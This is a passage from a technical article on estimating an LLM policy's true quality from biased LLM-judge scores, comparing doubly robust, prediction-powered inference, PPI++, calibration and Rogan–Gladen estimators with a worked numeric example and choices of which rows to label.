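In the second use, the log contains only judge scores, and the evaluator treats them as observed rewards in the residual. With correct weights, the estimator converges to 0.68 regardless of the prediction.

This holds even if m predicts gold labels perfectly. Suppose m is 0.60 for short responses and 0.50 for long ones. The direct method gives the true value, 0.52. But the residuals are judge scores minus these predictions, so their weighted mean is 0.2 × (0.60 − 0.60) + 0.8 × (0.70 − 0.50) = 0.16, and the correction raises the estimate to 0.68.

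Mandyam, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *CANDOR*, compare the two uses directly for medical decisions. A hospital's records show the outcome of the treatment that each patient received. Experts or an LLM can add annotations, which are predicted outcomes for treatments that the patient did not receive. The researchers prove that if the annotations only help to fit the prediction, the estimator is unbiased even when they are systematically wrong, as long as the weights are correct. If the annotations enter the residual alongside real outcomes, the bias is

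E_π[(1 − g) × annotation error],

where g is the share of an action's total weight that comes from real outcomes.

In the running example, suppose the log has a gold label for every response, and the judge scores one extra response of the other length for each prompt. The evaluator gives gold labels and judge scores equal weight. Long responses make up 20% of the log, so 20% of the rewards for long responses are gold labels and 80% are judge scores. The estimate therefore converges to 0.65, which is too high by 80% of 0.16, or about 0.13. With no gold labels, g is 0 and the bias returns to 0.16.

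Mandyam and colleagues tested their estimators on hospital records of intravenous potassium. They used the dosing of patients without kidney disease as the logging policy and the dosing of patients with it as the target policy. The reward was 1 if a patient's potassium level was within the reference range two hours after the dose. OpenAI's o1 model predicted the levels that other doses would have produced. With 100 of these annotations, the doubly robust estimator that used them only for prediction had the lowest error, and importance sampling with the annotations as rewards had the highest. The doubly robust estimators that used annotations in the residual still performed poorly when given more of them. The proof requires exactly correct weights, which the researchers did not have because they had to estimate both policies from the records, but the ranking of the methods matched the theory.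 In a simulation of a mobile health programme, systematic errors in the annotations harmed the estimates much more than random noise did.

Jiang and Li extend the estimator to a series of decisions by applying the correction at each step, with the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the remaining steps in place of R. The result is unbiased for the expected sum of recorded rewards, but if those rewards are judge scores, the judge's biases add up across steps. A judge that overrates every turn of a ten-turn conversation by 0.02 overrates the total by 0.20, unless the evaluator discounts later turns.

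### When the prediction and the reward are the same score

An evaluator with a single judge might use the judge's score for both the prediction and the reward. Then Rᵢ = m(xᵢ, aᵢ) = Sᵢ, so the residual is zero in every row and the log contributes no correction. The doubly robust estimate reduces to the direct method, which is the average judge score under the target policy.

The standard error is also much smaller. In the running example, it is √(0.68 × 0.32 / 10,000), or about 0.005, for the average score of 10,000 fresh responses from the target policy, compared with about 0.013 for importance sampling on 10,000 logged judge scores. The collapsed estimator's 95% interval, 0.671 to 0.689, is therefore about a third as wide, and the true value of 0.52 is 34 standard errors below the estimate. If the evaluator could compute each prompt's exact average score instead of sampling responses, only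 differences between prompts would contribute to the standard error. All prompts are alike in the running example, so the interval would have zero width.

A column of zero residuals shows only that the judge's predictions match its own labels, not that the predictions are accurate. An evaluator who sees residuals near zero should check which labels were used to compute them before trusting the interval.

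The doubly robust estimator of Landesberg and Narayan comes close to this case. They first use a gold sample to convert judge scores into expected gold labels. Both the "reward" and the prediction in the residual are converted scores. They differ only in that the conversion for the reward is fitted on the whole gold sample, while the conversion for the prediction is fitted without the part that contains the row being predicted. Landesberg and Narayan fit no separate model on the text of the responses. In their experiments, the estimator "effectively reduces to its outcome model", meaning the direct method. They attribute this to unreliable weights and poor overlap between the policies, but the design alone would leave little for the weights to correct. The conversion brings gold labels into the estimate, so it can reduce the bias of the raw scores. But the residual contains no gold labels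 that could correct errors in the conversion, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on the conversion.

### Why cross-fitting and fast convergence don't help

The unbiasedness proof assumes that the reward predictor is fixed in advance. If the evaluator fits it on the same rows that supply the residuals, the predictor can partly memorise their rewards, which makes the residuals too small. A predictor that memorises the whole log has zero residuals, so the estimator makes no correction. Jiang and Li advise splitting the data, fitting the predictor on one part and computing the estimate on the other.

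Cross-fitting lets the evaluator compute residuals on held-out data without wasting any of the log. The evaluator divides the log into several parts, fits the reward predictor on all but one, computes residuals on the part left out, and repeats this until each part has been left out once. Every row is then used for both fitting and residuals, but no row's residual comes from a predictor fitted to that row's reward.

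By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the bias E_π[(1 − ρ)(m − r)] is at most the root mean square error of the weights times that of the prediction. The standard error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so this product has to shrink faster for the usual interval to be valid. This product-rate condition holds if both errors shrink faster than 1/n^¼. With 10,000 rows, for example, errors of 0.1 in each part could produce a bias of up to 0.01, which equals 1/√n, while errors of 0.03 could produce at most 0.0009. Doubly robust estimators can therefore give valid intervals with methods such as neural networks, whose predictions often converge too slowly for the direct method to do so.

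Both techniques address errors in predicting the recorded reward. When that reward is the judge score, the prediction error is m − E[S|x,a], which can shrink to zero while the judge's own error, S − Y, stays the same. Cross-fitting a model of the judge score estimates the 0.68 more accurately. It can't prevent the collapse either, because a fixed judge gives a held-out response the same score in both places.

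A bound that is valid at every sample size has the same limitation. Dudík and colleagues prove one for the doubly robust estimator, but they expect it to be too loose in most applications. As the log grows, the bound shrinks to the product of the weight error and the prediction error. If the running example uses correct weights and predicts the average judge score for each length, the bound on the error is about 0.11 at 95% confidence with 1,000 logged judge scores. An estimate of 0.68 gives an interval from 0.57 to 0.79, which still excludes 0.52.

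Landesberg and Narayan's theorem for the doubly robust estimator assumes the product-rate condition, cross-fitting and "mean sufficiency". Mean sufficiency connects the judge score to the gold label by requiring that, once the score is known, the expected gold label does not depend on anything else about the prompt or response. The running example violates mean sufficiency, because 83% of the short responses that the judge passes are good, but only 57% of the long ones are. Collecting more data or splitting it differently would not change these percentages.

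### Whether a good judge makes the problem harmless

Bias from the judge can matter even when the judge is good. If S is close to Y for nearly every response, the estimator's target is close to V(π), whichever label appears in the residual. But the confidence interval is valid only if the bias is small compared with the standard error.

A better judge might have a bias of only 0.02 under the target policy, giving a mean score of 0.54. As with importance sampling, the confidence interval's coverage falls as the sample grows, from 93% with 100 fresh responses to about 2% with 10,000. A developer who only wants to know the policy's value to within 0.05 can still use this judge, but should not present the interval as a measure of total error.

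A very low error rate doesn't guarantee valid intervals either. If a judge disagrees with experts on 1% of the target policy's responses, its bias is at most 0.01. With 10,000 responses, that is up to two standard errors, and coverage could be as low as 48%. For the bias to do little harm, it would have to stay within a quarter of a standard error, or 0.00125.

Measured judge errors can be far larger. Xiang and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V3.1, a 671-billion-parameter model, as a judge without any correction. Its win-rate estimates were off by 0.15 to 0.23 across four target policies. Newer judges may do better, but such errors would have to be about a hundred times smaller for an interval based on 10,000 responses to be approximately valid.

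The objection is more convincing for comparisons between policies, because equal biases cancel out. In the running example the two biases differ, so a doubly robust comparison based on judge scores still favours the worse policy.

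## Correcting the judge with a gold sample

An evaluator can estimate the judge's bias from a small sample of gold labels and subtract it. In the simplest case, the target policy generates new responses, the judge scores all of them, and experts label a few at random. This case needs no importance weights. All the estimators below remove the judge's bias here, but some are less precise than an estimate from the gold labels alone.

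Suppose the target policy in the running example writes 10,400 responses. Experts label a random sample of m = 400, and the other N = 10,000 have only a judge score.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a method for scientists who have a few careful measurements and many cheap machine-learning predictions, such as predicted protein structures. For a mean, prediction-powered inference (PPI) adds two averages:

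V̂_PPI = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ + (1/m) Σ (Yⱼ − Sⱼ)

The first average covers the responses with only a judge score, and the second covers the gold sample. If b is the judge's bias under the target policy, their expected values are V(π) + b and −b, so their sum is an unbiased estimate of V(π). In the running example, the expected values are 0.68 and −0.16, which add to 0.52.

The two averages use different responses, so they are independent and their variances add:

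Var(V̂_PPI) = Var(S)/N + Var(Y − S)/m

The evaluator estimates both variances from the samples and computes the usual confidence interval. Judge scores are easy to collect, so N is usually large and the second term contributes most of the variance. The width of the interval then depends mainly on how much the residuals vary, so a judge that is nearly always right gives a narrow interval.

The judge in the running example is wrong too often for PPI to improve on the gold labels alone. With binary labels, the residual is −1, 0 or 1, and its variance is the disagreement rate minus the squared bias, or 0.36 − 0.16² = 0.3344. With 10,000 judge scores and 400 gold labels, the PPI estimate has a standard error of √(0.2176/10,000 + 0.3344/400) = 0.0293. The average of the 400 gold labels has a smaller standard error, √(0.2496/400) = 0.0250.

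When N is very large, PPI improves on using the gold labels alone only if Var(Y − S) < Var(Y), or equivalently 2Cov(Y, S) > Var(S). If gold labels and judge scores have equal variance, their correlation must exceed one half. The correlation is 0.28 under the target policy and about 0.50 under the logging policy, so the same judge would let PPI roughly break even under the logging policy.

### Why random labelling is enough

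The corrected estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the judge is, because unbiasedness requires only that responses be chosen for labelling at random. Random choice makes the mean residual in the gold sample an unbiased estimate of the mean residual among all responses.

Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao (1994) developed a more general estimator for incomplete data. Let D be 1 if a response has a gold label and 0 otherwise, let e be the probability that the evaluator assigned to labelling it, and let f be any prediction of the gold label. With n responses in total,

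V̂ = (1/n) Σ [ fᵢ + (Dᵢ/eᵢ)(Yᵢ − fᵢ) ]

The evaluator decides at random whether to label a response, so D/e has expected value 1 for every response, whatever its gold label. The second term therefore has expected value E[Y − f], and the whole estimator has expected value E[f] + E[Y − f] = E[Y]. The prediction f cancels out, so even a systematically wrong prediction doesn't bias the estimate.

This estimator has the same form as the doubly robust estimator, with the labelling probability in place of the logging policy's probability. An evaluator who picks the gold sample with a random number generator knows the weights exactly, and exact weights are enough to make a doubly robust estimator unbiased.

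In *Predictions as Surrogates*, Ji, Lei and Zrnic (2026) trace PPI to this older work. Robins and colleagues were mainly concerned with missing explanatory variables, but their theory also covers missing outcomes. Most PPI estimators correspond to particular choices of f with a constant labelling probability. If f is the raw judge score, the formula is PPI, except that the average judge score also includes the gold sample. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that their PPI estimator of a mean was already known in survey statistics as the difference estimator.

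The correction fails if the labelling is not random and the evaluator ignores this. Suppose the experts label only short responses because they are quicker to read. The mean residual is then zero, and PPI leaves the judge's 0.68 unchanged. If a short response is instead four times as likely as a long one to get a label, half the gold sample is short and the PPI estimate converges to 0.58. An evaluator who knows the labelling probabilities can divide by them, as in the formula above, and recover 0.52. Annotators who skip responses they find hard to grade cause a similar problem, but the probabilities are then unknown.

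In *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, Zihao Chen (2026) simulated this kind of failure for online experiments where a short-term signal, such as a website visit, stands in for a later outcome, such as a purchase. In one set of simulations, the chance of observing the outcome depended on the signal. Estimates from the observed outcomes alone were 4.7% to 8.5% too low. Estimates from a version of PPI were 0.1% to 2.1% too low, and those weighted by a correct model of the observation probabilities ranged from 1.6% too low to 0.7% too high.

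PPI also requires that the judge be independent of the data. An off-the-shelf model with a fixed prompt meets this condition. If the evaluator revises the prompt until the judge agrees with the gold sample, the residuals in that sample are too small, and the evaluator needs new gold labels to measure the bias.

### Choosing how much to rely on the judge

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, addressed the weakness that the running example exposes. They put a weight λ on the judge:

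V̂_λ = Ȳ + λ(S̄_N − S̄_m)

Ȳ is the mean gold label, S̄_N is the mean judge score of the 10,000 responses without gold labels, and S̄_m is the mean judge score of the gold sample. The two judge averages have the same expected value, so their difference is zero on average and the estimator is unbiased for any fixed λ. Setting λ = 0 uses only the gold labels, and setting λ = 1 gives PPI.

The difference between the judge averages indicates whether the gold sample is typical. If the judge passes 65% of the gold sample but 68% of the other responses, the gold sample probably contains slightly too few good responses, and the estimate should move up. How far it should move depends on how closely judge scores follow gold labels. The variance is a quadratic function of λ:

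Var(V̂_λ) = Var(Y)/m − 2λCov(Y, S)/m + λ²Var(S)(1/m + 1/N)

It is smallest at

λ* = Cov(Y, S) / [Var(S)(1 + m/N)]

In the running example, the covariance is 0.0664 and the best weight, λ*, is 0.0664/(0.2176 × 1.04), or about 0.29. With this weight, the standard error is 0.0240. PPI gives the judge more than three times as much weight.

The quadratic is symmetric around λ*, so a weight improves on the gold labels alone only if it lies between 0 and 2λ*. In the example, the upper limit is 0.59, so PPI's weight of 1 does worse than the gold labels alone.

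The minimum variance is Var(Y)/m × [1 − ρ²/(1 + m/N)], where ρ is the correlation between gold labels and judge scores. Here ρ² is 0.08, so even unlimited judge scores would cut the variance by only 8% and the standard error by about 4%. The 10,000 judge scores reduce the variance about as much as 34 extra gold labels would.

The evaluator estimates λ* from the data, a step that Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic call power tuning. In large samples, the tuned estimator is never worse than either PPI or the gold labels alone. With few gold labels, the estimate of λ* is noisy, and this guarantee is only approximate.

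The judge was more useful in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026), which estimated what share of the top four search results were relevant on a shopping benchmark, with human labels for only 30 queries. Those labels alone gave a standard error of 4.45. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments on 60,000 queries through PPI++ reduced it to 3.50, about what 48 human-labelled queries would give. The Sonnet judgments cost $946, while Claude 3 Haiku's cost $79 and gave a standard error of 3.86. Judging 3,000 queries instead of 60,000 made almost no difference, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty already came from the 30 human labels.

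### Predicting the gold label from the score

PPI++ multiplies the judge score S by a constant. A regression estimator instead uses a calibration map, f(S) = E[Y|S], to convert each score into the expected value of the gold label Y. The evaluator averages the converted scores over all responses and adds the mean residual, Y − f(S), from the gold sample.

In the running example, the map converts a pass to 0.42/0.68 ≈ 0.62, the fraction of passed responses that are good, and a fail to 0.10/0.32 ≈ 0.31, the fraction of failed responses that are good. A pass therefore raises the expected gold label by 0.31, whereas PPI treats it as raising the label by 1. The average converted score is 0.68 × 0.62 + 0.32 × 0.31 ≈ 0.52.

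Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this estimator has the lowest possible variance in large samples, given random labelling and no further assumptions about how scores and labels are related. They call it the EIF estimator, after the efficient influence function, which the proof uses. When both labels and scores are binary, the map has only two values and a straight line can fit both exactly, so tuned PPI++ does equally well.

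The two estimators can differ when the judge gives more than two scores. Chen and colleagues simulated a judge that sorts responses into three classes, while the gold label is a continuous quality score. They kept the average quality of the first two classes at 1 and 2 and raised that of the third from 3 to 9, which made the relation between class and quality increasingly nonlinear. PPI, PPI++ and the regression estimators all kept coverage near the intended 90%. The regression estimators that could fit this nonlinear relation had the narrowest intervals.

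The map can also use other features of the response, such as its length. The expected gold label is then 0.83 for a short response that passes, 0.25 for a short one that fails, 0.57 for a long one that passes and 0.33 for a long one that fails. Using all four values lowers the standard error from 0.0240 to 0.0236. The gain is small because even the best prediction from length and verdict leaves most of the variation in gold labels unexplained.

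Ji and colleagues expect larger gains when the model that supplies the predictions lacks some relevant information, was trained on a different population, or gives only coarse verdicts. They use flexible machine learning to fit the map, then add a tuning factor similar to λ. If the map is poor, the tuning factor reduces its influence, so in large samples the estimate is at least as precise as one based on the gold labels alone.

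### The Rogan–Gladen correction

An older correction comes from medical screening. Rogan and Gladen (1978) wanted to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee and colleagues recommend their formula for LLM judges. It uses the judge's sensitivity q₁, which is the share of good responses that it passes, and its specificity q₀, which is the share of bad responses that it fails. The judge's pass rate p combines correct and wrong passes:

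p = V(π)q₁ + (1 − V(π))(1 − q₀)

Solving for V(π) gives the estimator:

V̂_RG = (p̂ + q̂₀ − 1) / (q̂₀ + q̂₁ − 1)

Here p̂ is the pass rate among the responses without gold labels, and the gold sample supplies q̂₀ and q̂₁. The denominator estimates Youden's index, J = q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes good and bad responses equally often.

In the running example, the judge passes 81% of the target policy's good responses and fails 46% of its bad ones, so J is 0.27. The formula gives (0.68 + 0.46 − 1)/0.27, or about 0.52.

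Dividing by J magnifies every error in the numerator. With J at 0.27, an error of 0.01 in the pass rate becomes an error of 0.038 in the estimate. The standard error therefore grows in proportion to 1/J and the variance in proportion to 1/J². Lee and colleagues give the large-sample variance as

Var(V̂_RG) = [ p(1 − p)/N + (1 − V)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + V²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / J²

where V is short for V(π), and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good responses in the gold sample. With 192 bad and 208 good responses, the standard error in the running example is 0.086. With only 100 gold labels it would be about 0.17, larger than the bias of 0.16 that the correction is meant to remove. Fiedler cites a similar warning from epidemiology, where Greiner showed in 2003 that the corrected estimate can have a larger mean squared error than the raw one.

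Rogan–Gladen is closely related to PPI++. In the gold sample, the mean judge score equals ĴȲ + 1 − q̂₀. Substituting this into the formula gives

V̂_RG = Ȳ + (1/Ĵ)(S̄_N − S̄_m)

This is the PPI++ formula with λ = 1/Ĵ. The weight on the judge increases as the judge gets worse, when it should decrease to keep the estimate precise. The table compares the estimators on the running example.

| Estimator | Weight λ on the judge | Standard error | 95% interval | Gold labels that would give the same precision alone |
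|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold labels alone | 0 | 0.0250 | 0.52 ± 0.049 | 400 |
| PPI++ or regression on the score | 0.29 | 0.0240 | 0.52 ± 0.047 | 434 |
| PPI | 1 | 0.0293 | 0.52 ± 0.057 | 291 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 3.76 | 0.0859 | 0.52 ± 0.168 | 34 |

Judges this weak occur in practice. In Fiedler's biology test, Mistral Large had an estimated J of 0.09 when it graded Gemma 3 12B's answers, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.25. The interval includes zero, so the judge may have been guessing, and dividing by this estimate gives an almost arbitrary result. On mathematics questions, the same judge's J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

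Lee and colleagues also asked when Rogan–Gladen beats directly averaging the same human labels. For a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity and an unlimited number of judged responses, J has to exceed √½, or about 0.71, when half the responses are good, and has to be higher at other shares. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous models' answers, met this condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, another benchmark, so the same judge can be worth using on one task and not on another.

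### How the estimators compare in theory and in tests

In a January 2026 paper later published at the machine-learning conference ICML, Chen and colleagues prove that PPI never has a larger variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, and that the two variances are equal only for a perfect judge. This follows from the λ form, where the variance increases as the weight rises above its best value. That best value is never above 1, PPI uses 1, and Rogan–Gladen uses 1/J, which is at least 1.

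Their simulations used 2,000 responses with binary labels. They varied the share of good responses from 0.1 to 0.9, set sensitivity and specificity to 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8, and labelled 1%, 5% or 10% of the responses. They ran each combination 1,000 times and computed 90% confidence intervals. The intervals built on raw judge scores missed the true value far too often, while the corrected ones had coverage close to 90%. Where sensitivity and specificity were equal, PPI++ and the regression estimator gave the narrowest intervals, typically 35% to 55% narrower than PPI's. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6 (J = 0.2), Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from PPI++ and the regression estimator.

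The trouble comes partly from Rogan–Gladen splitting a small gold sample into good and bad responses. A 1% sample contains about 20 labeled responses, and only a few of them may be good. In one such case, with about three good responses, the typical error in the estimated sensitivity was 0.3. The intervals were very wide as a result, so their coverage was often above 90%.

The researchers then used real votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with 414 to 494 comparisons per pair. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 served as judges, with estimated J between 0.14 and 0.46. In each of 1,000 random splits, 10% of the votes became the gold sample. Intervals from the raw scores had 0% coverage in several cases. PPI++ and the regression estimator had close to 90% coverage, with average widths of 0.27 to 0.30. PPI's intervals were 0.35 to 0.44 wide, and Rogan–Gladen's were 0.76 to 0.96, which is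 nearly the entire range from 0 to 1.

Chen and colleagues did not include an estimate from the gold labels alone in this comparison. With 41 to 49 labels and a win rate near one half, an ordinary 90% interval would be about 0.24 to 0.26 wide. That is slightly narrower than the PPI++ intervals, so the judges may have saved no human labels at this sample size. The result supports PPI++ over the other corrections, but it does not show that adding the judges improved on using the gold labels alone.

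The ICML page for *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* describes calibration as "often, though not always" more reliable than modelling the judge's error rates, as the Rogan–Gladen method does. The paper's theorem assumes that the gold sample and the judged responses come from the same population. The main argument for Rogan–Gladen applies when they come from different populations.

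### When the share of good answers shifts

Lee and colleagues consider a gold sample that the evaluator collected earlier, when the share of good answers was different. They assume the judge's sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same. For example, the new questions might be easier, so more answers are correct, but the judge is as good as before at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

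Let V₀ be the share of good answers in the population that supplied the gold sample, and V the share among the responses under evaluation. The average judge score differs between the two populations by J(V − V₀), so an estimator with weight λ converges to

V₀ + λJ(V − V₀)

Rogan–Gladen has λ = 1/J, so it follows the full change and converges to V. PPI follows only a fraction J of the change. PPI++ and the regression estimator usually follow even less, because they give an imperfect judge a weight below 1.

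The main simulation by Lee and colleagues uses a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, so J is 0.6. With such a judge, if 75% of answers were good in the population that supplied the gold sample but only 50% are good in the population being evaluated, Rogan–Gladen converges to the correct 0.50. PPI converges to 0.60, and averaging a calibration map from the old sample gives 0.66. The map fails because 90% of passed answers were good in the old population, compared with 75% in the new one. When Lee and colleagues simulated such shifts, only Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased.

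Rogan–Gladen also allows more freedom in choosing the gold sample. Sensitivity is estimated only from good responses and specificity only from bad ones, so the evaluator can collect the two kinds in different proportions, as long as the examples of each kind are representative. Lee and colleagues start with about ten of each, then collect more of whichever kind will narrow the interval most. In simulations with 1,000 judged responses and 200 gold labels, this gave narrower intervals than an equal split. With an equal split, coverage stayed close to 95% for every share of good answers. On real votes for six Chatbot Arena models, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, coverage was 95% to 99%.

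However, constant error rates are a strong assumption. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail if length, style or prompt type affects the judge. It fails in the running example, where specificity is 0.75 for short responses and 0.40 for long ones. Reusing error rates from the logging policy's responses would change the target policy's judge score from 0.68 to 0.70, which is further from the true value of 0.52.

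Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for short and long responses, correcting each group, and combining the results. This would remove the bias in the example. But J is only 0.2 for long responses, so the correction multiplies errors in that group by five, and long responses make up 80% of the target policy's responses.

When an evaluator can label a random sample of the target policy's own responses, PPI++ and the regression estimator are better choices than Rogan–Gladen because they are more precise and do not assume constant error rates. Rogan–Gladen is worth considering when the gold labels come from another population, the judge's J is high, and there is evidence that the judge's error rates have not changed.

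### The uncertainty of a fitted map

A calibration map fitted on a gold sample has sampling error, and an evaluator who treats the map as known can report an interval that is far too narrow. Suppose the evaluator fits the two-value map on the 400 gold labels, replaces each of the 10,000 verdicts with 0.62 or 0.31, and analyses the results as if they were observed labels. These values have a standard deviation of 0.14, so the calculated standard error is 0.0014 and the interval extends 0.003 to either side. The estimate's actual standard error is about 0.024, so the interval would contain the true value in about 9% of repetitions.

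The calculated interval leaves out the uncertainty in the map's two values. The judge passed about 272 of the gold-labelled responses and failed about 128, so these values have standard errors of about 0.029 and 0.041. Weighted by the shares of passes and fails, the errors combine to √(0.68² × 0.029² + 0.32² × 0.041²), or about 0.024. Judging a million responses would make the calculated interval ten times narrower but would not reduce this error.

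For a map this simple, including the gold residuals corrects the standard error without changing the estimate. The map consists of group averages, so the residuals in the gold sample add up to exactly zero. Their variance is about 0.23, and dividing it by 400 gives the missing part of the squared standard error.

A more flexible map can fit some of the noise in the 400 gold labels. If the evaluator fits a separate value for each of 100 groups of responses, the variance of the residuals is about a quarter too small, and an interval based on them is too narrow. The evaluator should instead use out-of-fold residuals from cross-fitting on the gold sample.

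*Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) adapts PPI for evaluators who have no ready-made predictor and must train one on the small labelled sample. The method uses every label for both training and inference. Zrnic and Candès found that it was consistently more powerful than the simpler approach of training on some labels and using the rest for PPI, and that its intervals varied less from one run to the next. Ji and colleagues also use every label for both purposes when they fit their calibration maps.

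Another remedy is a bootstrap that repeats the whole procedure. Fiedler resamples the gold-labelled and judged-only responses separately, then recalculates the corrected estimate each time. If the correction uses a calibration map, each repetition must refit the map on the resampled gold labels. In the running example, the two values would then vary by about 0.029 and 0.041 across repetitions, as they would in new experiments. A bootstrap that resampled only the judged responses and kept the map fixed would again give the misleading standard error of 0.0014.

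Neither remedy is reliable when the gold sample contains too few examples of a rare outcome. In a test on advertising data with 30,000 users and few observed purchases, Zihao Chen found that 95% intervals from PPI++ covered the true value only 85.0% of the time. Safety evaluations can have the same problem. If 1% of responses are harmful, a random gold sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. The evaluator then has no information about how often the judge misses harmful responses, and resampling the same 100 labels can't supply any.

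## Corrections for logged data with few gold labels

When the evaluator can't sample new responses from the target policy, only the log is available, in which every row has a judge score and a few rows also have a gold label. The gold-labeled rows show the judge's errors on the logging policy's responses, so the evaluator has to reweight those errors as well as the scores to correct an estimate for the target policy.

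### An estimator with both corrections

In the running example, reweighting the logged judge scores gives an estimate of 0.68. If the evaluator then labels a random sample of rows and adds their mean residual of −0.04, as in PPI, the estimate falls only to 0.64. Applying importance weights to the residuals, as the doubly robust estimator does with gold labels, changes their mean to −0.16 and brings the estimate to the true value of 0.52.

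The general estimator allows any prediction f of the gold label, such as the raw judge score or a calibration map f(S), and any known labelling probabilities. Let L be 1 if a row has a gold label and 0 otherwise, and let e be the probability with which the evaluator chose that row for labelling. Then

V̂ = (1/n) Σ [ wᵢfᵢ + wᵢ(Lᵢ/eᵢ)(Yᵢ − fᵢ) ]

The weight w corrects for the difference between the policies, and L/e corrects for the missing labels. The probability e may depend on anything the evaluator knows before labelling, including the response, its score and its weight, but it must be above zero for every row with a positive weight.

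The estimator is unbiased if the evaluator knows w and e. As with fresh responses, L/e averages 1 over the random decision to label a row, so f cancels and the row's expected contribution is wY, as if it had a gold label. Averaging over rows then gives E_π0[wY] = E_π[Y] = V(π). The prediction f must not depend on the labels used to correct it, so an evaluator who fits f on the gold sample should use cross-fitting.

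A reward model m(x,a) can serve as a further prediction:

V̂ = (1/n) Σ { m(xᵢ, π) + wᵢ[ fᵢ + (Lᵢ/eᵢ)(Yᵢ − fᵢ) − m(xᵢ, aᵢ) ] }

This is the doubly robust estimator with f + (L/e)(Y − f) in place of the recorded reward. Its expected value is E_π[m] + E_π[Y − m] = V(π). The map f can use the judge score of a logged response, while the reward model m has to predict the reward of any response the target policy might give. When e is known, the estimator is still unbiased if either the weights are correct or m is correct for the gold label. According to *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (2024), a reward model tends to reduce the variance when the rewards vary a lot but their differences from the model's predictions vary little.

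Because gold labels remain in the formula, the judge is needed only to improve precision. Kallus and Mao (2020), in *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects*, take the same approach to medical outcomes that researchers seldom observe, such as long-term health, when short-term measurements are plentiful. They treat the unobserved outcomes as missing data and derive the best possible precision with and without the short-term measurements. They don't need the stronger assumption that the short-term measurements can replace the outcome, which they say almost always fails in practice. Landesberg and Narayan also give the L/e correction, but only for fresh responses.

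### The variance of the estimate

The variance has one part from the choice of rows in the log and another from the choice of rows to label. Given a row's contents, its contribution has mean wY and variance w²(Y − f)² × e(1 − e)/e². Adding the variance of the mean to the mean of the variance gives

Var(V̂) = Var(wY)/n + (1/n) E_π0[ w² × (1 − e)/e × (Y − f)² ]

Part of the estimate's variance would remain even if every row had a gold label. The rest comes from missing labels, and it is large for rows that combine a high weight, a large residual and a small chance of being labeled.

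Suppose the running example has 10,000 logged rows and 400 gold labels. Var(wY) is 1.36, so the first part alone gives a standard error of 0.012. The table shows the total standard error for two predictions and two ways of choosing rows.

| Prediction f | Rows labelled at random | Rows labelled in proportion to weight × typical residual |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdict | 0.057 | 0.030 |
| Expected gold label for each verdict and length | 0.045 | 0.025 |

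The choice of rows matters more than the choice of prediction. Even the best combination has a standard error of 0.025, the same as the plain average of 400 gold labels on fresh target responses. A perfect reward model would lower the first part of the variance from 1.36/n to 0.81/n, but the total standard error would only fall to 0.024, because most of the variance comes from missing labels.

An evaluator who can generate fresh responses but has gold labels only for logged ones can average the predictions for the fresh responses and correct that average with weighted residuals from the log. Nam, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates*, use this design for medical treatment. They observe a new treatment policy for a short time, predict each patient's long-term outcome, and correct the average prediction with weighted residuals from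 historical patients. They assume that patients with the same early course have the same expected later outcomes under both policies. In simulations of HIV and sepsis treatment, their estimators gave accurate predictions from the first 10% of the treatment period. In the running example, 10,000 fresh judge scores would reduce the standard error only from 0.057 to 0.056 if the 400 gold labels still came from random log rows.

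### Which rows to label

For a fixed number of labels, the variance is smallest when the labelling probability e is proportional to c, up to the limit of 1, where c is the importance weight w times the root mean square residual for that kind of row. A row adds c²/e to the variance, so a small increase in e reduces the variance by c²/e² per extra label. The best plan makes this reduction equal across rows below the limit, so c/e must be the same for each of them.

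The next table shows how many gold labels the running example needs for a standard error of 0.025 in the residual term, with the judge's verdict as the prediction. The counts assume independently drawn rows and enough judge scores to make their average practically exact.

| Labelling plan | Gold labels | On short responses | On long responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rows of the log | 2,023 | 1,618 | 405 |
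| Fresh responses from the target policy | 535 | 107 | 428 |
| Log rows in proportion to w × typical residual | 526 | 79 | 447 |

All three plans label between 400 and 450 long responses. The random plan also labels 1,618 short ones, each with a weight of 0.25. A developer who already has a random gold sample of the log should therefore expect it to provide much less information about a new policy than its size suggests.

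Labelling in proportion to the weight w alone takes 535 labels, the same as labelling fresh responses, because the labelled rows then contain short and long responses in the target policy's proportions. Also using knowledge of where the judge makes larger errors saves only nine more labels. This helps because the evaluator can calculate the weights before buying any labels but has to guess the size of the judge's errors.

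The literature on active inference concentrates on that guess. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, collect more labels where a model is uncertain and rely on its predictions where it is confident, while keeping the confidence intervals valid. On a log, the evaluator would also multiply the uncertainty by the weight. Poor uncertainty scores can give worse results than random labelling. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) attributes the noisy estimates and wide intervals in such cases to extreme labelling probabilities. If a judge is confidently wrong about a group of responses, the evaluator labels few of them, and each labelled response enters the estimate with a large factor 1/e.

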